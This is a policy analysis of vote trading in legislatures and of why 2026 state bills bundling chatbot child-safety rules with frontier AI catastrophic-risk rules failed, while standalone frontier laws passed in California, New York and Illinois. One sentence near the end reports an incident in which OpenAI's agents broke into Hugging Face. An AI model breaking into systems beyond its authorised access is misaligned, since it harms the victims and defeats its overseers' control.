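Legislators rarely put a trade in writing, so researchers infer it from votes. They usually study farm programs, because only a few districts grow sugar or peanuts and no single crop's districts come close to a majority. If members from sugar districts vote for peanut subsidies, they may be trading votes, or they may just like farm subsidies.

Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, designed a test to separate these explanations. Earlier models of voting in Congress accounted for a member's measured ideology but not for the part researchers can't observe. Stratmann's model used the correlation between the unexplained parts of members' votes to control for both hidden ideology and trading agreements. He found trading coalitions on some votes but not others.

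In a broader study, *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, Stratmann (1995) examined votes on which observers had reported deals among urban, labor and farm interests. He found that these deals were widespread, that many Democrats had changed their votes because of them, and that the Democratic party had helped its members organize them. These findings are encouraging for a trade between frontier supporters and unions within one party. They are less relevant to the bipartisan coalitions that AI bills often need, because no party organization holds those coalitions together.

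Food stamps are the most famous case of vote trading. *Logrolling in an Institutional Context* describes the usual account, in which members from farm districts, who were finding it harder to pass commodity programs, backed food stamps in exchange for urban votes. The evidence is abundant but anecdotal. Weingast and Marshall cite the political scientist John Ferejohn's argument that urban members of the Agriculture Committee had an advantage over other possible partners because they sat on the same committee as the farm members. Both sides also wanted benefits that would continue for years, so neither could collect what it wanted and then abandon the deal.

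It is harder to show that vote trades decide which bills become law. FEE, a free-market education group, summarizes research in which vote trading had no clear effect on legislative outcomes but did improve the traders' chances of promotion. This account is secondhand, and trades could matter for a few close bills without showing up in the average effect. Still, evidence that members trade votes doesn't show that trading would have saved a particular bill.

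Trading also has a hostile counterpart, the "killer" amendment, which opponents attach to a bill to make it unpassable. Wilkerson, one of the political scientists who later counted hitchhiker bills, examined 76 alleged killer amendments from two Congresses in the 1990s and couldn't attribute any bill's defeat to one of them. So the fear that adding a frontier chapter would defeat a child-safety bill on the floor of Congress is probably overstated. Legislators who want the popular bill can usually see the problem and vote the addition down, as the second example also predicts.

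### Which groups have something to trade

Miller sets out conditions, drawn from Riker and Brams, for two legislators to make a simple trade:

- They are on opposite sides of both bills.
- Each is in the majority on one bill and the minority on the other.
- Each cares more about the bill she is losing.
- Each casts a deciding vote on the bill she is winning.

The first condition excludes many of the obvious partners. A Democrat who sponsors frontier rules and already votes for every union bill has no additional vote to offer the unions. A Republican who wants frontier rules and usually opposes union bills could offer her vote, if the count is close enough for it to matter. But voting for a union bill would anger the employers who support her, so she would have to care a lot about frontier rules.

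| Group | What it would need from frontier supporters | Opponents it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Votes for stronger versions of their bills, such as a right for parents to sue; money for enforcement | Chatbot companies, app stores, free-speech groups |
| Unions | Votes for notice of AI layoffs and limits on software that manages workers | Employers in nearly every industry |
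| Creators | Votes for consent and payment when companies train models on their work, or copy a voice or face | AI developers with much more at stake; some online platforms |
| Consumer advocates | Votes for rules on automated decisions and pricing, and for a right to sue | Banks, insurers, landlords, hospitals, retailers |

Unions come closest to the first example. Their AI bills are contested, they have members in many districts, and some legislators care a great deal about keeping their support. Frontier supporters could also offer them something within the frontier rules. Unions generally favor whistleblower protection, and frontier supporters would give up very little by extending it to more of a developer's workers. The drawback of a deal with unions is that employers with no connection to frontier models would start lobbying against the bill.

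Creators would bring fewer new opponents because they are mostly fighting the same developers. But a developer that could accept publishing a safety plan might spend heavily against a bill that also made it pay for training data. Creators also need Congress more than the states, since federal copyright law overrides most state laws that give similar rights. A state frontier bill could therefore do little for them on training data, though it could still include rules on copied voices and faces.

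Consumer advocates also have bills that face opposition, but many of their allies in the legislature probably support frontier rules already. Frontier supporters would gain few votes by trading with them and would take on the opponents of Colorado's 2024 act. Child-safety groups have the most popular cause and the least need for help, so their support would be valuable but hard to win.

In Congress, frontier supporters also have the power to refuse a bad exchange, which all four groups want. A bill that trades federal frontier rules for broad preemption could wipe out state laws on chatbots, hiring and deepfakes. Frontier supporters could promise to oppose any such bill unless it leaves those laws alone, and ask the other groups to insist on frontier rules in return. Each group would then be protecting something it already has, which takes fewer votes than passing something new. But the promise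 would be a political IOU, with all the problems that Weingast and Marshall describe. Frontier supporters would be tempted to break it if they were offered a strong enough federal frontier statute.

### One opponent with a veto

A majority can outvote C, but overriding a governor's or president's veto is harder. The president in Krutz's example accepted two bills he disliked to get eight he liked, but he would have vetoed the package if he had disliked the two enough. Suppose a governor values X, a child-safety bill, at +2. If Y, the frontier rules, is worth -1 to him, he signs the package, and the frontier rules become law because of the bundle. If Y is worth -5, he vetoes both, even though he would have signed the child-safety bill on its own.

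Bundling also raises the risk of a veto when the objections to each part are unrelated. If a governor is 10 percent likely to veto X and 40 percent likely to veto Y, a package of both has a 46 percent chance of being vetoed over at least one of them. Separate bills have the same problem if a clause lets neither take effect without the other, since vetoing one stops both.

A veto is also harder to override when the bill is a package. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who opposes frontier rules needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto. In the second example, X alone has unanimous support, but C opposes it once Y is attached. Senators like C would help override a veto of a child-safety bill but would help sustain a veto of the package.

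Child-safety sponsors can work out in advance that if a governor's office objects to the frontier chapter, they would lose little by dropping it, because their own bill has the votes without it. A union whose bill would fail alone has more reason to insist on keeping the chapter, because it would lose less if the governor vetoed everything.

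## What happened when four states joined child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill?

All four bills failed. In 2026, legislators in Utah, Tennessee, Nebraska and Illinois tried to make AI companies publish plans for preventing both catastrophes and harm to children. Members who voted on these bills almost always voted yes, but committees or legislative leaders kept all four from a final vote. Separate chatbot bills in the same states did only somewhat better, so the catastrophic-risk provisions can't fully explain the failures.

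### What the four bills had in common

The sponsors took the main duties of California's SB 53 and added similar duties for chatbots that children use. Large frontier developers would publish a plan for catastrophic risk and follow it, and companies with big chatbots would do the same with a plan for child safety. Both groups would report safety incidents to the state.

Child safety and catastrophic risk had very different triggers for reporting. The text of HB 286 published by the Utah Legislature defines a child safety incident as a chatbot treating a minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. One victim is enough, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have reported some events less serious than a catastrophe, such as the theft of a model's weights (the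 numbers that determine how it behaves). But most reports would probably have been about children, because few companies train frontier models and millions of teenagers use chatbots.

Companies had 15 days to report a child safety incident or a frontier incident, but the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applied only to frontier incidents. If a chatbot was encouraging a child to commit suicide, its developer would still have had 15 days to tell the state.

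Utah's bill required two plans. Nebraska's and Illinois's required a single "public safety and child protection plan", though Nebraska's was closer to two plans under one name. According to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026), frontier developers would have covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, while chatbot providers would have covered sexual abuse material and harmful conversations with minors. A company in only one of these businesses would have written half the plan. The two subjects did share an enforcement system, including one set of whistleblower protections, so the earlier argument about sharing the cost of a reporting office could apply to these bills.

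Utah set the same penalties for child safety and catastrophic risk, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nebraska's maximum penalty was $1 million for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a chatbot provider.

The bills differed most in which chatbots they covered.

| Bill | Chatbots covered | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | At least 1 million monthly users, and run by a large frontier developer | House floor calendar |
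| Tennessee HB 1898 and SB 2171, as amended | At least 1 million monthly users and $25 million in annual revenue | Passed the House |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | At least 10 million monthly users in the US | Floor calendar, with an amendment to replace its entire text |
| Illinois SB 3261 | At least $25 million in annual revenue | Senate subcommittee |

The child-protection duties in Utah's version applied only to frontier developers that ran their own chatbots on their own models. A companion app that ran on a model licensed from another company would have had no duties under the bill, however many teenagers used it. Anyone in Utah who mainly wanted to regulate companion apps needed a different bill.

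### Who backed them

Tennessee's and Illinois's bills were both titled the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, and Nebraska's had much of the same wording, so the sponsors probably worked from a common template. The most visible group behind it was Secure AI Project, a nonprofit. Its analyst Andrew Doris testified for Nebraska's bill and briefed a state advisory council on Tennessee's.

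Adding child safety to the bills brought in groups that would have had little reason to testify about biological weapons. At Nebraska's hearing on February 9, supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and the state attorney general's office. Nobody testified against the bill. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt supported Utah's HB 286, as did ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms.

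An opinion article in Deseret News also cited a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, in which more than 70 percent of Utah voters wanted AI companies held seriously liable if their systems hurt people or damaged public infrastructure. That suggests voters were receptive to regulation, but HB 286 would have penalized companies for breaking its planning and reporting rules rather than making them liable for such harm.

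### Utah: a one-sentence memo

Rep. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won an 8 to 0 committee vote for Utah's HB 286 on January 27. On February 5 the House "circled" the bill, putting it on hold without a vote. A week later the White House sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), with one sentence below its heading. The memo says the administration is "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", without giving reasons.

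Axios, which first reported the memo, said White House officials had been urging Fiefia for two weeks not to move the bill. A source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

The hold came a week before the memo, so the memo can't have caused it. The calls might have, since they began around the same time as the hold, but no source establishes which came first. Later events are better evidence of the White House's influence. HB 286 stayed on hold for almost four weeks of a 45-day session. Leaders sent it to the Rules Committee on March 3, and on March 6, the last day of the session, the House struck its enacting clause, the formal step that kills a bill.

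Utah's bill died in the House, although accounts differ. The list of actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a page from a bill-tracking service, includes no Senate action, and PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature* (2026) also reports that the bill never left the House. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate, perhaps because the White House memo was addressed to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. KSL, a Utah broadcaster, corrected an article that said the bill had passed.

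Among those with power over the schedule, House Speaker Mike Schultz gave the clearest explanation. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that he sympathized with the administration because the bill involved "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". He told reporters in the same conversation that the House would "for sure" move ahead with Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots.

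HB 286 didn't require the federal government to do anything. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let developers remove material from published plans to protect national security. But it would have required private developers to report to Utah about risks such as biological weapons, which may be what Schultz had in mind. Either way, he objected to the bill's frontier AI provisions.

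Fiefia's chatbot bill, HB 438, came much closer to passing. It would have required operators of companion chatbots to remind minors that they were talking to a machine, block content that encouraged suicide, and direct users in crisis to help. According to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the House passed it 68 to 1 on February 20. The Senate rejected it on March 5, with 12 votes in favor and 15 against. It needed 15 in favor to pass.

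Legislators had already softened HB 438. Cabrera reported in February that the bill would require hourly reminders for minors. The final version required them every three hours and limited fines to $2,500 per violation, according to the Better Utah Institute's summary. The sponsors produced three new versions on the day of the Senate vote alone.

Cullimore, who had received the White House memo, was HB 438's Senate sponsor, so the memo evidently didn't turn him against chatbot rules. He said lawmakers couldn't resolve the industry's last-minute concerns (McKellar, Cabrera and colleagues, *2026 Utah Legislature ends with feelings of one long 'Groundhog Day'*, 2026). Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), a machine-written summary of the debate, adds that opponents thought the definition of a companion chatbot might cover education and mental health tools. It also lists a 29 to 0 vote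 that day for changes to Utah's App Store Accountability Act, which deals with age verification. So senators who unanimously approved one online child-safety bill were willing to reject another over its definitions.

Utah did enact a deepfake bill, which requires platforms to get a person's consent before their tools generate an intimate image of that person. The House approved it unanimously, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists March 24 as the date the governor signed it. The legislature also passed a bill clarifying that defamation law covers AI-generated content.

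The dispute with the White House didn't hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting senator in the state Senate primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5.

### Tennessee: 94 to 0, then nothing

Tennessee's bill passed every recorded House vote unanimously, by 7 to 0 in a subcommittee, 20 to 0 and 11 to 0 in two committees, and 94 to 0 on the floor on April 16. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that the Senate had sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee the day before the floor vote. House members could vote for a child-safety bill knowing that it might go no further, so the 94 votes are weak evidence of how many would have supported it against serious opposition. The House text reached the Senate on April 20 and did not advance.

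The sponsors had tried to deal with federal objections in advance. Doris told the state's AI Advisory Council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the current text reflected its feedback, as reported in StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). StateScoop couldn't establish which changes the White House had asked for. Together, the amendments did the following:

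- set the minimum size for chatbots and excluded those in video games and customer service;
- narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk to the most extreme harms;
- let companies publish summaries of their safety practices in place of fuller disclosures;
- exempted academic research and made the protections for minors more specific.

The bill also let state officials accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting standard, if Congress passed one. Utah's and Nebraska's bills had similar provisions.

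It isn't clear how much of the frontier half remained in the bill in the Senate. Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), another machine-written summary, describes an April 7 amendment that reduced the bill to rules for large chat services, but StateScoop's article from the following week still describes the bill as including catastrophic-risk plans. If the summary is right, the Senate shelved the bill even after removing most of what the White House might have disliked. No source explains why senators sent it back.

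NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, had written to two Senate committees to oppose the Tennessee bill. Its March letter, *Testimony in Opposition to the Tennessee General Assembly SJC on SB 2171* (2026), made one argument that applied only to the child-safety half. The bill would require a company to publish a plan for preventing harm to minors, and NetChoice argued that if a child was later hurt, the family's lawyers could use the plan to show what the company had known and promised. The bill gave families no new right to sue, but NetChoice thought it would make existing lawsuits easier to win. A frontier-only bill wouldn't have raised this objection in the same form, so adding child safety gave opponents another reason to fight the bill.

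Tennessee's other chatbot bills lost most of their content. SB 1700, by Sen. Raumesh Akbari, would have barred minors from companion chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm or sexual conversations, let families sue, and set penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Some trackers list it as enacted, which is accurate but misleading. According to Legilist's *SB 1700* (2026), the Senate replaced the entire text on April 14 with an order for a study by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body. A second amendment removed the study's January 2027 deadline, and TACIR now plans to finish it in January 2028.

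Tennessee's SB 1493 would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide, but lawmakers turned that bill into a study as well. According to TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026), the only chatbot rule Tennessee enacted in 2026 bars chatbots from presenting themselves to the public as qualified mental health professionals.

### Nebraska: same number, different bill

Judging only by its dates, Nebraska's LB 1083 seems to have run out of time. Sen. Tanya Storer made it her priority bill on February 19, which normally moves a bill up the queue. A committee sent it to the floor calendar on March 24, and the legislature indefinitely postponed it on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

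But the committee had already voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text, including the frontier rules, with another senator's chatbot bill, LB 939. If the legislature had passed LB 1083 as the committee recommended, Nebraska would have had no rules on catastrophic risk.

LB 939 was stricter on chatbots than the text it replaced. It would have barred minors from chatbots with human-like features, required platforms to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit, and let adults and parents sue for $100 to $10,000 per incident. The Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference had testified for both bills, and the switch gave them tougher rules on the subject they cared about. As in the earlier example, the committee stripped frontier rules from a popular bill, but it also replaced the popular part with stricter rules, and that version died too.

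A different chatbot bill, LB 1185, did become law. Governor Jim Pillen signed the bill, called the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, on April 17, the day LB 1083 died, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The wiki is not the most reliable source. The same roundup listed a comprehensive chatbot bill as awaiting the Tennessee governor's signature, but TACIR's account shows that no such law resulted.

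### Illinois: stuck in a subcommittee

The combined bill made the least progress in Illinois, the only one of the four states that Democrats control. Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced SB 3261 on February 3. The Senate sent it to a subcommittee on AI and social media on February 18 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Cutinello reported in The Daily Line that Edly-Allen presented it with two other bills at a hearing. After that, FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists only extensions of the committee deadline, the last to May 22, and no votes.

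Edly-Allen had also introduced SB 3262, which would have banned certain features in companion chatbots, required audits and made operators respond to users in crisis. It went to the same subcommittee on the same day.

In mid-May, with less than a month of the session left, Illinois Senate Democrats announced a package of eight separate AI bills covering consumer protection, education and transparency (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*). The state did enact frontier rules that year, but through another statute, SB 315.

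### Why the child-safety half didn't protect the rest

Federal policy gave sponsors reason to think that including child safety provisions would protect the frontier rules. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child protection, and so did the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. Doris argued that Tennessee's bill qualified, because it dealt with child safety and transparency and didn't tell companies how to build their models.

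NetChoice argued that the exception was much narrower and plainly didn't cover the frontier duties. It said the child-safety duties also fell outside the exception, because the March framework protected only "laws of general applicability", such as existing bans on child sexual exploitation, and not rules written specifically for AI chatbots.

Utah's experience supports NetChoice's reading of the frontier duties. The administration opposed HB 286 as a whole, and apparently didn't offer to accept it if Fiefia removed the catastrophic-risk provisions. But NetChoice's reading of the child-safety duties looks too strict. No source reports a White House objection to HB 438, which was also a chatbot-specific rule, and Governor Spencer Cox told PBS Utah that the White House wanted states to "do everything [they] can to protect kids". The exception seems to have protected bills that dealt only with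 child safety, and adding a second subject gave the administration something to oppose.

Including child safety did make the White House's position more awkward. The Deseret News article accused the administration of breaking its promise to Republican states, and ParentsRISE! complained that unelected officials in Washington were trying to kill the bill without engaging with it. But this pressure fell on officials who don't answer to Utah voters, and Schultz could respond to it by supporting HB 438.

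All four states also had a separate child-safety bill in the same session. Legislators could therefore protect children without accepting the frontier rules, so bundling the two gave the frontier rules little leverage. In Utah and in Illinois, a single legislator sponsored both bills. To gain more leverage, a sponsor would have to hold back the separate bill, risking a protection she believes in to help a different one. Many child-safety groups would reasonably refuse to support this.

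Federal opposition can't explain all four failures. Illinois Democrats had little reason to defer to the Trump administration, but the subcommittee still didn't advance SB 3261. In Nebraska, the committee statement gives no reason for replacing Storer's text, and no source connects the change to the White House.

Lack of time explains even less. Fiefia introduced HB 438 two weeks after HB 286, and it overtook HB 286 within a month. The Tennessee Senate was busy in mid-April, but it passed SB 1700 as a study the day before it sent SB 2171 back to committee. Nebraska's bill was on the floor calendar for over three weeks. Time probably does matter indirectly, since leaders prefer not to spend the last days of a session on a bill that will cause an argument, but in that case the bill died because of the argument.

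Chatbot bills that would have imposed significant costs on companies also met serious resistance, even when they did not mention catastrophic risk. The Utah Senate rejected HB 438, Tennessee turned two bills into studies, and Nebraska's LB 939 lapsed. Sponsors of the combined bills were counting on child safety to get the frontier rules passed, but legislators find it much easier to support child safety in general than to agree on specific duties.

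### How much four failures can prove

Four failures are close to what we'd expect even if combining the two issues made no difference. If each bill had the national average chance of passing, a little under 12 percent, all four would fail about 60 percent of the time. Even if combining the issues had tripled that chance, all four would fail nearly one time in five.

The comparison with the chatbot bills is also weak. Six of these have a clear outcome: Utah's HB 438, three Tennessee bills, and Nebraska's LB 939 and LB 1185. Two of the six became law as actual rules, while none of the four fused bills did. If two of these ten bills had been picked at random to succeed, both would have been chatbot bills a third of the time.

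Even these calculations treat the bills as independent, which they weren't. They had similar texts, came up in the same few months and faced some of the same opponents. A single change in Washington could have altered the result in several states at once. The states also weren't a random sample, since sponsors may have added child safety where they thought frontier rules would struggle to pass on their own.

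Comparing a combined bill with a frontier-only bill in the same legislature is more useful, because it can show whether adding child safety helped the frontier rules. Comparisons with chatbot bills can only show whether the frontier rules made the child safety rules harder to pass. In Illinois, the frontier-only bill became law, while the combined bill never got a vote. One pair of bills can't separate the effect of combining the two subjects from differences in sponsors, timing and leadership support.

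## How did California, New York and Illinois pass frontier rules on their own?

All three states limited their rules mostly to disclosure. Earlier bills in each state would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the current laws contain no such ban. The milder bills also won support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much the weaker duties and the company support each helped the bills pass. Illinois went further than the other two by requiring annual outside audits.

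### California: a veto, then a lighter bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's bills. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. He signed SB 53 a year later. The two bills covered nearly the same disasters. SB 1047 targeted "critical harm," meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

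| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; large developers must follow their own published framework |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first harmful violation, 30% for later ones | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
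| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Transparency | Published safety plan and audit report, with redactions | Published framework, a report with each new model, and summaries to the state of risks from in-house use |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
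| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors who worked on critical risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |

SB 53 is weaker on most of these, but its fines are easier to impose. SB 1047 reserved its largest fines for violations that hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first violation of that kind was at least $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, but the attorney general can seek it even when a developer only fails to publish a report. SB 53 also gives the public more information about each new model.

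In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. That objection can't fully explain the veto, because he later signed SB 53, which also uses a size threshold. After the veto he asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener wrote those ideas into SB 53, so the bill Newsom signed followed his own advisers' recommendations.

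Wiener also tried to keep audits. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, but he removed the requirement before the final vote. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both California and New York.

SB 53's public computing cluster, CalCompute, may have made the bill slightly more attractive to legislators, since universities and startups could use it. Wiener's first version of the bill, in early 2025, contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and he added the safety duties later. But the cluster can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53, because he had vetoed SB 1047, which included the same cluster.

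### New York: the governor's edits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by wide margins in June 2025. Legislators had already dropped audits from the original draft because of industry opposition, according to a report in the newsletter Transformer, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). The version that passed was still tougher than SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts that SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered.

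New York governors often sign a bill only after legislative leaders promise to pass the governor's changes in the next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and the legislature passed her changes in 2026. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. The heavier duties now apply to large developers, defined as frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The June version defined them by training spending instead, so a startup that spends $200 million on training but earns little would have been a large developer then but isn't one now. A $3 million fine would be less than 0.6 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

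Hochul's version isn't weaker in every respect. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 victims to 50 and kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both firms say it requires no audits, although one news report says it requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

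A bundle might have helped legislators keep the release ban if it had included something Hochul wanted enough to accept the ban, but nobody tested this.

### Illinois: child safety out, audits in

Illinois's SB 315 grew out of SB 3261, the combined child-safety and frontier bill that stalled in a Senate subcommittee. Sen. Mary Edly-Allen sponsored both. Senate Democrats announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, as one of eight separate AI bills, after private negotiations and nearly 11 hours of hearings in April. The Senate passed it 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July.

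Edly-Allen left the child-safety plans out deliberately. She attributes the change to "recommendations and red lines" that came up during the negotiations, but doesn't say whose they were (Moore 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). They are unlikely to have come from Anthropic, because it supported HB 4705, a House bill by Rep. Daniel Didech that kept the child-safety plans. They more plausibly came from OpenAI, which wanted a standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms, but no source shows that it objected to the child-safety provisions.

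Another likely reason is that Senate Democrats wanted Illinois's law to match those in California and New York. Schweikert quotes Sen. Bill Cunningham, who led the package, as saying that the three states cover about 40 percent of the US AI market. Neither of the other two laws had child-safety plans, so keeping them in Illinois's law would have made it an outlier.

Child safety moved to its own bill, SB 316, which the Senate passed with the rest of the package. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, it would require chatbot companies to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. According to Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026), Didech was still promoting the child-safety rules in HB 4705 in early May. Three weeks later he was the House sponsor of SB 315, which did not include those rules.

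Child safety wasn't the only thing that Edly-Allen gave up. The text of SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, said that a large developer could not use or release a frontier model if doing so would pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk." The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in the Senate on May 19, has no such rule. It also made these changes:

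- Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. Under SB 3261, any theft counted.
- The attorney general sees the audit report with the developer's redactions. SB 3261 would have let him read the full version.
- The attorney general can't update the definition of a frontier model by rule, so the legislature will have to pass a new law if the computing threshold goes out of date.
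- The framework and audit duties start in 2028, a year later than under SB 3261.

Other changes made the bill stronger. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in SB 3261, and the maximum penalty for a repeat violation rose from $1 million to $3 million.

Audits are SB 315's big addition compared with the California and New York laws, but the bill kept them from SB 3261, which had required them every year. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor, with no financial ties to it, to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, said that nothing in the first version would have stopped his next-door neighbor from being an auditor.

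*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency agency and the nonprofit Secure AI contributed to the amendments that followed. The amendments set qualifications for auditors and protected companies' confidential information. According to Capitol Wolf's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Didech told reporters that his staff and colleagues had looked into whether anyone could do the audits, and that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could. Because the bill covered one subject, negotiators could spend the last two weeks of the session fixing one disputed provision.

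The audits check only whether a company followed its framework. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, pointed out that a company could pass with a model that is "still a risky thing to have out in the world" (WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)). The ban in SB 3261 would have addressed that case, at least in theory.

California legislators have also worked on auditing. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private organizations to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor, but both would have complemented a law like Illinois's by making qualified auditors easier to find.

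### Who changed sides

OpenAI changed its position the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. In 2025 it pressed Newsom to let developers satisfy California's rules by complying with federal or European ones. It ultimately endorsed SB 53, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy*.

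*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes the two companies' April 2026 dispute in Illinois as a fight over liability. OpenAI had testified for SB 3444, which would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. After an outcry, it told senators in May that it didn't support the shield and had backed the bill for its other provisions. It endorsed SB 315 the same week.

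Anthropic has been more consistent. In August 2024 it said the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It endorsed SB 53 before the final vote in 2025, and in Illinois it supported both SB 315 and the broader House bill.

OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism." Encode (2026), an advocacy group, reproduces a Politico interview in which OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the plan was to "use a bunch of the big states to come together and mirror each other". The states would set a national standard in practice while Congress was deadlocked. Three states with similar laws can do this because a developer that sells nationwide has to comply with them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three state laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier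 AI* (2026).

OpenAI gains from this because one set of duties is cheaper to follow than fifty, and because it can help choose which duties spread. Supporters of frontier rules gain too, since each new state has a tested text to copy and at least one large company that won't fight it. But the shared text could also become the most that states are willing to require. Jeremy Kudon, whose American Innovators Network represents startups, complained that the Illinois audits broke the principle of three states following the same framework. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab worried that modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm."

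Illinois went beyond the template anyway by requiring audits. OpenAI accepted this and praised the audits in a Daily Herald opinion piece as a more rigorous accountability requirement. To protect the audits, Illinois legislators let developers comply with a federal standard in place of the state law only if that standard requires audits at least as strict.

Forkast reports that OpenAI has since backed more mandates in California, and links this to the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Illinois's bill was already law by then, so the incident can't explain OpenAI's support for that bill.

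### Why did these bills pass?

The three standalone laws might have passed because they were narrow, because they were weak, because the companies endorsed them or because Democrats controlled the states. The bills that failed in the same states help distinguish between these explanations.

| Bill | Ban on releasing models that are too risky? | OpenAI and Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic was lukewarm | Vetoed |
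| SB 53 (California) | No | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI did eventually | Became law |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 (New York) | Yes | Neither endorsed it | Governor insisted on changes |
| RAISE Act, amended (New York) | No | Both expressed support | Became law |
| SB 3261 (Illinois) | Yes | Anthropic supported the similar House bill | Stalled in subcommittee |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | Both endorsed it | Became law |

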